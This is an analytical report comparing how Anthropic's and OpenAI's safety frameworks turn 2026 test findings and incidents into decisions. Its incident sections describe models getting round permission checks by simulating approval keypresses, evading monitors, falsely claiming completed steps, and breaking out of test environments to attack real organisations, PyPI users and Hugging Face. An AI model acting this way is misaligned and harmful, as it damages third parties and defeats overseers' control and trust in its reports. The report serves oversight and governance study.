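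If a company starts building safeguards before finishing its determination, the determination need not add to the total delay. Suppose the determination takes 60 days and the safeguards take 80 days to build. A company that waits for the determination before building needs 140 days. If it starts both at once, it needs 80, and it can switch on the safeguards then even if its evaluators ask for another two months. Anthropic used its head start to test the new safeguards on an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It paid outside researchers to look for ways around that model's classifiers, which are separate AI models that block dangerous requests and answers.

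This approach burdens both users and Anthropic. The classifiers sometimes block legitimate questions and add what Anthropic calls moderate computing costs, and the company had to set up a system for exempting trusted organisations. Opus 4 may not have needed these protections. Anthropic limited the burden by initially aiming the classifiers only at biological weapons, although the threshold also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. It also kept the option of removing the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

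Outsiders are also worse off because a company that already has the safeguards in place has less reason to finish determining whether a model passes a threshold. Eleven months later, Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview against its newer threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. It wrote in the model's *System Card* (2026) that it was hard to be confident whether a model passes the threshold, and it applied strong safeguards anyway. It added that it may analyse a threshold in less detail when it already has the safeguards to keep the risk low. This is reasonable as long as the safeguards work, but it does not help with a more dangerous threshold whose safeguards nobody has built yet.

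Anthropic called its use of ASL-3 precautionary, and the early preparation was voluntary. By the day of release, however, Anthropic couldn't show that Opus 4 was sufficiently far below the threshold, so version 2.2 required the company to act as though the model had crossed it. People who track the company's promises still care whether a model has reached a threshold or is only being treated as if it had. A reader of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked whether this distinction meant that Anthropic had technically not broken an earlier commitment.

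Eight days before launching Opus 4, Anthropic also weakened the ASL-3 security standard under which the model launched, though it described the change as a minor revision. The standard already did not require protection against "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working under a government's control. Version 2.2 extended this exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

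### Claude Mythos Preview and the 24-hour review

Early in 2026, signs during training suggested that Claude Mythos Preview would be far more capable than Anthropic's earlier models. Until then, Anthropic had let staff use a new snapshot (a version of the model saved partway through training) as soon as routine tests suggested it was ready. Staff could then run it in coding agents that act inside the company's systems with little supervision. Anthropic worried that a misaligned model could do damage there, so for the first time it held the model back for a 24-hour review.

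For that day, only a small group of testers could use Mythos Preview, and Anthropic kept it out of agentic internal tools such as Claude Code. Specialists in alignment, interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) and security ran about a dozen assessments at the same time. These included:

- automated tests for misbehaviour, some of them on a version of the model that researchers had altered to make it less aware of being tested
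- checks on whether the model deliberately did badly in tests of dangerous abilities
- a replay of a week of real requests to Anthropic's internal coding agents
- attempts by security specialists to get the model to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys

The team combined its findings into a single recommendation, and research leadership reviewed it before the company lifted the block. These steps therefore all took place within about a day. Anthropic mentions no role for the CEO, the board or the LTBT. The review could keep the model out of the company's agentic tools, but the block did not cover training.

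The testers found no evidence that the model was pursuing consistent goals of its own, and it refused to steal weights or keys even under pressure. They also found that it was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side tasks without a monitor catching it, and that it sometimes claimed to have taken steps it had not. They recommended going ahead, and staff began using the model on 24 February.

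Anthropic later counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all of them with early versions. In one case, a block stopped the model from starting a second agent whose permission checks were switched off. The model started the agent with the checks on, then wrote a script that simulated the keypress for approving each request. Anthropic considered the overall risk manageable, but admitted that it had not known how risky these early versions were when it first deployed them. The 24-hour review had missed the most concerning behaviour, which Anthropic found only by monitoring staff use.

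Rare behaviour is hard to find in a day of testing. In its monitoring, Anthropic found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses. If the rate were exactly 0.01%, the chance of seeing no attempts in *n* independent responses would be 0.9999ⁿ. That is about 90% for 1,000 responses and 37% for 10,000, and testers would need about 30,000 responses for a 95% chance of seeing at least one attempt. Clearly dishonest behaviour occurred in fewer than 0.0002% of responses, so testers would need at least 1.5 million for the same chance of seeing it. They can find bad behaviour in fewer responses by choosing situations that provoke it, but they have to guess what those situations are.

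A longer review would have allowed more tests, but it would not have solved another problem Anthropic identified. The gate kept most employees from using the model, so the review lacked the variety of tasks that later exposed its faults. The automated tests also struggled to imitate very long working sessions, and the short review period encouraged testers to look for the most obvious failures. Anthropic concluded that it should have rehearsed the tests on an even earlier snapshot. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published with the system card on 7 April, reported errors in the company's training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. Anthropic did not think these errors posed significant risks with this model, but wrote that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

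Anthropic promised to repeat the review for future models but did not say whether it would again last 24 hours. Its August Risk Report has a section on review before internal deployment, so the practice seems to have continued in some form. Version 3.4 of the policy does not include the 24-hour window among its time limits, so Anthropic can shorten or drop the window without changing the policy.

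Anthropic also released Mythos Preview only to selected partners, a restriction it said its policy had not required. It did so mainly because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic did use the policy's procedure to analyse the risks, and the RSO made the final judgement on how the model changed the previous Risk Report. Anthropic published the result on 7 April, 42 days after staff began using the model.

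### The July 2026 incidents

In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model attacks a fictional network to find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environment.

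Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how three models attacked real systems during evaluations. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it identified the target as real.

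Anthropic's published accounts give this order of events:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into real systems; nobody notices until August |
| April | The earliest of the three incidents above takes place |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models attacked Hugging Face |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts reviewing its own test transcripts, finds signs of internet access and stops all cybersecurity evaluations |
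| 24 July | Staff identify the three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and starts contacting the affected organisations |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses the incidents to the public |
| August | Staff find the January incident while collecting transcripts for METR |
| 31 August | Anthropic publishes an account of paused evaluations and training |

Anthropic staff stopped the tests on the day they first saw evidence, before they had confirmed any break-in, and identified all three incidents the next day. The January incident had gone unnoticed for between 173 and 203 days, depending on its exact date, although transcripts recording it existed throughout. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.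 It began the wider search because a competitor had disclosed a similar incident two days before. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the attacks themselves.

Anthropic does not say who ordered the halt. Its July and August posts do not mention approval by the CEO and the RSO or use of the Responsible Scaling Policy's procedure. The halt therefore looks like an operational decision made outside the policy, though either officer may have taken part. The policy mainly governs decisions to go ahead and leaves the company free to pause on its own initiative.

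Stopping training sets a company back much more than stopping an evaluation, and less is known about how Anthropic decided to pause training. On 31 August Anthropic revealed that it had also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. These are practice tasks on which a model learns by earning rewards for success. Most of this training had resumed by then, but some environments were still waiting for a manual review or a better monitor. Anthropic did not say when the pause began or who decided on it, and had not mentioned it in July. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had already announced its own pauses.

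Anthropic used the time to build a monitor that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers to confirm before each evaluation that the environment is sealed, a check that the earlier tests lacked. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the recorded incidents, the new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour. Some slower monitors, which review a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the attack by Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led them to treat the attack as part of a simulation.

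The quick disclosure contained mistakes. On 30 July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because the models had written that they believed the targets were simulated. After investigating for longer, it concluded that the models had explained away strong evidence that the targets were real. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims in July, and that its wish to disclose quickly had limited the analysis. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the January incident. A second search covered about 481 million and found no others of similar severity. METR has agreed to investigate independently, initially for eight weeks.

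Even so, waiting for a complete account would probably have been worse. The affected organisations needed to know that someone had broken into their systems, and Anthropic could correct its explanation later.

### Earlier pauses in 2026

Anthropic had also interrupted its work before July. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model started writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month. During the freeze it flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments, and it returned those to use only after fixing the problems.

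Also in April, the security team led a company-wide effort to strengthen Anthropic's defences, which took priority over research where necessary. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic does not say who led the other interruptions.

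Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings from its automated monitors as false alarms. The evidence never reached anyone who might have acted on it, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The company is now tightening its rules for dismissing warnings.

### The three decisions compared

| Case | Finding | Decision | Days between | Decider | Gate |
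|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 | Signs of progress in tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet; date unknown | To prepare the safeguards: after February 2025 launch, exact date unknown. In use from 22 May 2025 | Unknown | Unknown; the policy gave the decision to the CEO and the RSO | Yes, before public release |
| Internal use of Claude Mythos Preview | Signs of strong abilities during training; date unknown | To allow wide internal use: by 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review | Unknown | Research leadership reviewed the recommendation; final decider unknown | Yes, before use in agentic internal tools |
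| Halt to cybersecurity evaluations | Signs of internet access in transcripts, 23 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 0 | Unknown | No |

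## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and recommends what to do. Anthropic has no standing body with this role. OpenAI's chief executive (CEO) or a designee then makes the decision. The CEO does not have to follow the SAG's advice, and the board can reverse the decision. None of these steps has a deadline in days.

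### The version in force

OpenAI has published two versions of its framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* on 18 December 2023 and version 2, the *Preparedness Framework*, on 15 April 2025. On 18 August 2026, the company announced that it was rewriting the framework because, as Constantin reports, the text no longer fitted the systems it was building. It had apparently not published a replacement by late November, so version 2 remains in effect.

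OpenAI was still applying the framework after the August announcement. On 1 September it designated Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity and linked that judgement to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025), which announced version 2. In May 2026 it had also published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit new laws, but it described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation (OpenAI, 2026).

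In version 2, OpenAI committed to reviewing the framework at least once a year and "potentially" updating it. A review was therefore due by April 2026, though OpenAI may have carried one out without changing the text. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but Astra reached that level before the update. This was an expectation rather than a promise, but it mattered because OpenAI had not yet written a standard for Critical safeguards.

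### The High and Critical thresholds

Version 2 sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of its three tracked categories, the areas of risk that OpenAI measures most closely. A model at the High threshold significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route. A model at the Critical threshold opens a new route to severe harm that has no ready precedent. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

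| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and builds working attacks on them without human help, or devises and executes new kinds of attack from a general goal |
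| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research |

If a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deploying it. OpenAI can continue training the model, but needs stronger security during development. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI also needs sufficient safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. Under its guidelines, OpenAI is to halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

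Suppose tests suggest that a model in training has crossed a cybersecurity threshold, and the SAG takes 60 days to determine which one. OpenAI may have spent those 60 days on development it should have stopped if the threshold is Critical, whereas High would have allowed training to continue, provided its security was good enough. OpenAI partly guards against this by also requiring extra safeguards for models "forecasted to reach" Critical, but it does not specify how likely a model must be to reach Critical before the requirement applies.

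The heavier consequence also gives OpenAI a reason to put off a Critical determination, the same incentive Williams and Freund saw in Anthropic's old policy. OpenAI also partly controls how long a halt lasts, since it writes the missing standard itself. The guideline on halting mentions only the need to specify safeguards, but elsewhere version 2 requires them to be sufficient in practice, so writing the standard should not be enough to resume work.

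At the High threshold, the requirements for internal use vary by category. In cybersecurity, OpenAI must have safeguards against a misaligned model before deploying it internally on a large scale. For biological and chemical risks, the guidelines call for safeguards against misuse only before external deployment. For self-improvement, they list only security controls, although internal use matters most in this category.

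One of the two tests for the Critical self-improvement threshold has a built-in delay. The first test, which OpenAI calls a leading indicator, is whether the company has an AI agent that is better than human research scientists. The second, a lagging indicator, is whether the model can produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keep this up for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. If "several months" means three, OpenAI could develop about three new generations, equivalent to about 60 weeks of progress at the 2024 pace, before the test confirmed the acceleration.

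"Sufficiently minimize" also leaves much to judgement. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a blog post critical of the company, AI Lab Watch welcomed version 2's clearer structure and its attention to misaligned models in internal use, but objected that the sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance, so OpenAI had not committed to very much. This also affects timing, because the SAG can't easily tell when it has enough evidence if nobody has defined how sure it needs to be.

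### From test results to a decision

OpenAI ties its reviews mainly to deployments. It reviews every frontier model it plans to release and any agent that substantially extends what AI can do, including significant agents that only its own staff use. A major change to an existing model's conditions of use, such as releasing its weights, can also require a review. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) decides whether unclear cases need one. A deployment needs no new review if an existing report on safeguards already addresses its risks. If OpenAI forecasts a severe risk before a model's release, it can choose a checkpoint during training for review.

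The procedure for a covered model runs as follows:

1. Staff run automated tests. Each has a score, fixed in advance, which indicates that the model may have reached a threshold. They compile the results into a Capabilities Report and send it to the SAG.
2. The SAG determines that the model has crossed a threshold or that it has not, or asks for a "deep dive". This can include laboratory studies, outside evaluations and attempts by experts to draw dangerous help from the model.
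3. If the model needs safeguards, staff write a Safeguards Report. They list the ways severe harm could come about, match safeguards to each, give evidence of how well these work and estimate the remaining risk.
4. The SAG recommends deployment, asks for more evidence about the safeguards, or finds them insufficient and proposes better ones or different conditions of release.
5. The CEO or a delegate makes the final decision.
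6. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees the decision, and the board may reverse it.

The SAG can ask for more evidence in both step 2 and step 4, with no limit on the number or length of rounds. For example, three rounds of three weeks each would take 63 days. If staff already use the model, these rounds could prolong the exposure, since OpenAI has not promised to suspend use while the SAG waits for results.

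If a model seems likely to cross a threshold, OpenAI shortens the process by starting work on the safeguards before the SAG has made a formal determination. Anthropic likewise started work on safeguards for Claude Opus 4 before making a formal determination.

| Step | Who acts | Time limit in version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Send the Capabilities Report | Staff | Before deployment, no number of days |
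| Determine whether the model has crossed a threshold | SAG | None |
| Carry out a deep dive | Staff and outside experts | None |
| Report on the safeguards and recommend a response | Staff, then the SAG | Before deployment, no number of days |
| Decide | CEO or delegate | None |
| Inform the SSC | Not specified | None |
| Review or reverse the decision | SSC or board | None |
| Carry out the decision | Not specified | None |

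Version 2 keeps the beta's urgent procedure for risks that develop rapidly, under which OpenAI can ask the SAG to deal with a report faster than usual. If the danger calls for an instant response, the group's chair should also arrange one with the company's leaders. OpenAI still doesn't specify how many hours or days this should take. The only fixed periods in the decision-making rules are SAG members' one-year terms and the yearly review of the framework.

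If OpenAI finds after a release that its safeguards are not working as expected, it will check the information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. It doesn't name the person who must start this review or promise to restrict the model until the review ends. It also doesn't set a regular interval for retesting released models, even though it regards any single set of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, since people may later find better ways to prompt the model or connect it to tools.

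### Advice that the CEO can reject

The CEO, or a delegate, appoints the SAG's members and its chair. Members serve for a year, and leadership can reappoint them. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so the SAG can send a recommendation without reaching agreement. Two months before version 2, OpenAI (2025) described the group as a way "to provide structured oversight and decision making". Under version 2, the SAG oversees how OpenAI carries out the framework, but it cannot stop a deployment.

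Leadership can approve or reject any SAG recommendation, and a rejection requires no further steps. The CEO does not have to give the SAG written reasons, wait a set number of days, ask it to reconsider or refer the disagreement to the board. OpenAI does commit to documenting the SAG's decision and reasoning. Employees can request a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, within limits for very sensitive information, so they might discover a disagreement. For major deployments, OpenAI also publishes its reasons for going ahead.

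One objection is that the CEO, who is responsible for the company's revenue, can overrule advisers chosen for their expertise in catastrophic risk. The CEO can also decline to reappoint them when their one-year terms end. An adviser who expects the CEO to reject a recommendation may soften it in advance, and no record would show that they had done so.

Both versions of the Preparedness Framework let OpenAI's leadership decide without the agreement of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), so that the SAG cannot "filibuster". Otherwise, a divided or slow group could block a decision indefinitely, including a decision to add safeguards. OpenAI also relies on its board to correct bad decisions by leadership.

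The concern about filibusters justifies letting the CEO act when the SAG is late, but not letting the CEO release a model after the SAG has advised against it. OpenAI could have let the CEO restrict or stop a model without the SAG but required the SAG's agreement for a release. The arrangement does at least make clear who decides, unlike most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues studied.

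OpenAI's leadership may also lower the company's requirements in a category if a competitor releases a High or Critical model in that category without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Anthropic does not require its safeguards to be better than the competitor's, but it does require board approval when such a comparison plays a major role, which OpenAI does not. The SAG considers the risk from competitors' models whenever it assesses safeguards, even if OpenAI does not formally lower its requirements.

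### What the SSC knows and what it can do

Under version 2, the SSC can review decisions and require reports and information from leadership. Only the full board can reverse a decision or order a different course. The committee could presumably ask the board to do so, but OpenAI has set no deadline for either to act.

In September 2024 OpenAI made the SSC independent and gave it, together with the full board, authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Version 2, published seven months later, does not mention this authority. The power to delay a release can do more good than the power to reverse one, because withdrawing a model does not undo what people have already done with it. But the committee can only delay a release it knows about in time. OpenAI promises it "visibility into processes" but does not say when this visibility begins. If the CEO approved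 a release and the committee heard of it only after the model was public, OpenAI would not have breached version 2.

The board's authority to delay releases also helps little with a model still in training or used only by staff. The board would need its broader power to order a revised course of action, and would first have to learn that the model was a problem.

Under the 2023 beta, the Preparedness team sent the board a monthly report, and the board also received every case that the SAG chair forwarded to leadership. OpenAI specified that the board would get appropriate documentation "without needing to proactively ask". Version 2 contains none of these provisions. The board can still overrule the CEO, but it is no longer guaranteed to see the advice on which the CEO is acting.

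### What survived from the beta

| Provision | Beta (December 2023) | Version 2 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Regular reports | Monthly, to the SAG, leadership and the board | None; reports accompany deployments |
| Appointment of the SAG | By leadership, in consultation with the board | By leadership |
| Final decision | CEO or delegate | CEO or delegate |
| Decisions without the SAG | Allowed | Allowed |
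| Board's power to reverse a decision | Yes | Yes |
| Urgent procedure | At the Preparedness team's request, no time limit | At the request of an unspecified "we", no time limit |
| Safety drills | At least yearly, as a recommended minimum | "Deprioritized" |
| When to test | As often as needed, including whenever effective compute had more than doubled | Before each covered deployment |
| Outside checks | Audits of test results, at intervals set by the SAG or on request | Outside testing if OpenAI judges that a deployment warrants it and testers are available |

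OpenAI kept the hierarchy almost unchanged but removed most of the fixed intervals. It attributed some of the changes to its faster pace of releases. Advances in reasoning let it improve models with less new training, so it wanted automated tests that could keep up, and occasional deeper studies to check them. If the company releases models often, testing before each deployment can happen more often than monthly. But a monthly report would also have reached the directors in a month without a release, when a model in training might have been improving quickly.

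OpenAI also changed how it judges safeguards. Under the beta, staff tested a model without its safeguards, then repeated the tests with them on, and OpenAI could release the model only if the second risk score was "medium" or below. In version 2, OpenAI called this approach flawed and replaced it with a separate assessment of each safeguard. It also dropped the "low" and "medium" levels, which it said had played no part in its operations. The new method is probably better at revealing a weak safeguard, since a model can refuse every question in a test and still comply with a determined attacker's requests. The change also removed a fairly simple rule for when OpenAI had to delay a release.

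The loss of the beta's safety drills matters particularly for studying delay. OpenAI intended the drills to build "muscle memory" for fast-moving emergencies and to test how its response held up under the pressures of its business and culture. In version 2, it said it was shifting its attention to continuous testing of its safeguards. Such testing shows whether an attacker can get past a filter, but not whether a tester who finds something alarming on a Saturday can reach the CEO before Monday. A yearly drill would give a company at least a rough measurement of its total delay.

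The beta also included an imagined emergency that resembles the later case of Astra. The Preparedness team discovers a better way of prompting models, forecasts that the next model will reach critical risk in cybersecurity within six months, and asks for the fast track. The SAG and the CEO agree with the evidence, and OpenAI does not continue training the model until safeguards bring the risk down to "high". The board does not overrule them. OpenAI gave no duration for any step, even in this example, and left the example out of version 2.

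The beta made the Preparedness team responsible for writing monthly reports and requesting the fast track. Version 2 assigns the team neither task. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

### Safety cases and stage reviews

OpenAI has introduced new requirements through announcements without changing version 2 of the framework. Several apply to training and internal use, where the framework sets the fewest conditions for proceeding.

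After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI introduced a monitor that samples every token (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. Constantin reports that this adds about 20% to the computing power OpenAI needs. OpenAI now requires the monitor for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as its earlier model Sol. It had not been monitoring the model that attacked Hugging Face because it had underestimated that model's capabilities. The 30-minute target covers the first step in the process, the finding, for which version 2 sets no time limit.

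On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation "should be required" before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is hard to anticipate. It published initial guidelines on technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of misalignment incidents, and said it was working on a framework to codify them.

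Six weeks later, OpenAI had made part of this a condition for running its systems. On 9 November it announced Control Room, a central service that authorises research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that every research job that uses a model as an agent must have a link to an approved safety case. Each job gets an identification number, and whenever it needs output from a model, the system checks with Control Room that the job may continue. A monitor can end a job by sending its number to Control Room. If Control Room fails, all jobs lose access to models.

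Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because these authorisations are stored temporarily, and OpenAI hopes to reduce this delay to zero. If an alert takes 30 minutes and the monitor triggers a stop immediately, worrying activity can last 30 minutes and 35 seconds. If a person has to decide, the decision adds time, and OpenAI has published no limit for it. These figures apply only to activity that a monitor detects. They do not limit how long the SAG can take to determine that a model has reached a threshold.

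In a safety case, researchers must show that a job is safe enough before they start it. The protection this gives depends on who approves the case and how much evidence they demand. A company running many research jobs could come to approve them routinely, especially if one case covers a whole class of jobs.

In a post on 18 November, OpenAI explained which protections it relies on at each stage of a model's life. At the research stage it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, and it has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of the isolation. Later it relies more on the model's own alignment and on controls in the surrounding systems. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the post, notes that staff can give an internally deployed model access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. In the review before internal deployment,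 OpenAI therefore decides whether to trust a model with much more access than it had in training.

OpenAI wrote that its determinations at these stages "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC. This is weaker than version 2, under which the SAG reviews the reports for every covered deployment. It seems more likely that OpenAI has added many smaller determinations, some of which never went to the SAG before, and will send on only the important ones, because version 2 still applies, including its requirements for covered deployments. The wording could also mean that staff can now decide some matters without the SAG. OpenAI has not published a rule for which determinations must go to the SAG, so the staff responsible for a stage could decide that a finding is not important enough to send on.

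The reviews also rely on staff being willing to report bad news. In the autumn of 2026, Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the SSC, the SAG and a third body, the Mission Advisory Council. Wang had co-led the company's safety cases programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they denied leaking information to the press and said they had worked within the company's norms. They warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. The letter gives only their side of the dispute. Version 2 lets any employee raise concerns about possible violations, and OpenAI promises to track and investigate these concerns "appropriately". The framework sets no deadline for an investigation and does not require anyone to tell the SSC the result.

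## OpenAI's decisions from June to October 2026

OpenAI stopped, delayed or restricted work on its most capable models several times between July and September 2026. Some of these decisions followed tests of a new model's capabilities, and others followed incidents involving the company's agents. Under the Preparedness Framework, test results go to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), but incidents went first to security engineers and on-call staff, whose decisions the framework hardly covers.

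| Date in 2026 | Capability route | Incident route |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | | A team notices agents using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet |
| 18 June | | Agents access an Australian Medicare portal |
| 27 June | | A security alert leads staff to the message board; they let the test run continue |
| 5 July | | Staff open a security incident and take a compromised server offline |
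| 7 July | | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 11–13 July | | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 19 July | | Another alert; staff begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | | OpenAI links its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | | OpenAI tells the public |
| 25 July | | OpenAI stops all training and use of the model mainly responsible |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out the Critical level for Astra and pauses some work on it | |
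| 18 August | | OpenAI reveals a two-week training pause; its largest run is still on hold |
| 28 August | | OpenAI restarts its largest run |
| 1 September | OpenAI designates Astra Critical | |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra | |
| 10 September | | OpenAI reports the Medicare access to the Australian government |
| 20 September | | A research model gets around network restrictions; a wider pause begins |
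| 25 September | | OpenAI has announced the wider pause by this date |
| 28 September | The press reports that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | |
| 1 October | | Training resumes |
| 23 October | | OpenAI discloses that training has resumed |

### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

In early August, a few days of tests on Astra, a model not yet released, showed large gains in programming and cyberattack skills. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day.

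OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. It also began monitoring every agent running on the model, including during training and evaluation. The monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, and alert security staff, who can interrupt dangerous activity.

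Work that met the new requirements could continue. By 18 August this included some of Astra's training and evaluation, but OpenAI had yet to move a significant number of jobs to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research first.

Meanwhile, evaluators gathered evidence for a firmer judgement. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks on software flaws that are already public. Astra might have seen those flaws in its training data, so staff built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then had the model attack a well-protected browser and operating system. It escaped from the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer itself. In the operating system,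 it gave an ordinary user account full control.

OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement. Staff needed part of that time to build one of the tests, but OpenAI does not say when it ran any of them, so the decisive result could have come in the first week.

The wait mattered less than it might have because OpenAI had stopped some work on Astra while it investigated. It applied stricter controls as soon as it could no longer exclude the Critical level, in line with version 2's rule for models forecast to reach that level. If it had waited for the formal determination, work would have continued under the old controls for those 25 days.

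After putting new safety and security requirements in place, OpenAI restarted a large reinforcement learning run for future versions of Astra on 28 August, four days before it announced the designation. Version 2 requires sufficient safeguards during the development of a Critical model, so the timing raises the question of whether anyone had formally judged the safeguards for this run. On 1 September OpenAI declared Astra's safeguards sufficient for release, but it did not say separately whether they were sufficient for development.

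### Who approved Astra, and when

Under version 2, the decision on Astra should have passed from the SAG to the chief executive or a delegate, with oversight from the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). In its announcements of 7 August and 1 September, OpenAI writes only "we" and mentions none of these people or bodies. All the steps may have happened in the right order, but outsiders cannot date any of them.

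OpenAI announced the determination and its verdict on the safeguards together. Two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. Two days is very little time to write a report on the safeguards, have the SAG review it and get the chief executive's approval, so most of this work must have happened before 1 September. OpenAI was already strengthening the safeguards by early August.

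The company had evidence that the work had helped. In tests of whether the models could be tricked into assisting with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Evaluators also gave both models extremely hard tasks in an environment where the models could attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the problem. Sol attempted an attack in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. For forbidden requests that Astra did not refuse, OpenAI relied on other safeguards, including classifiers and limits on access. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

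The directors on the SSC had two days to ask for a delay before release if they first heard of the plan on 1 September, or almost four weeks if they had followed the evaluations since 7 August.

On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Astra's planned successor, after the model fell short in alignment tests. It is unclear whether the chief executive made that decision alone, on the SAG's advice or after pressure from directors. It is also unclear when the worrying results first appeared, so it is hard to say how long the decision took.

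### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's staff had evidence of dangerous behaviour on at least three occasions before the attack of 11 to 13 July. The details come from the company's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), published on 26 August.

The trouble began on an internal server called Artifactory, which supplied software packages to agents so they would not need the open internet. On 12 May, an agent that could not find a file left a note on the server asking other agents for it. As more agents found the notes and added their own, the server became a message board. By 26 May, they had found a flaw that let them fetch internet pages through the server.

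Around that time, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and also noticed some forbidden internet access. This was the first known finding, and it came about 46 days before the attack. OpenAI has not explained what the team did next. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that weaknesses in how the company escalated early warnings contributed to the incident.

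On the second occasion, 27 June, a security tool detected a port sweep (a search for open connections) inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws. They realised that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. Agents had gained administrator access to the server the day before, though there is no sign that the responders knew this.

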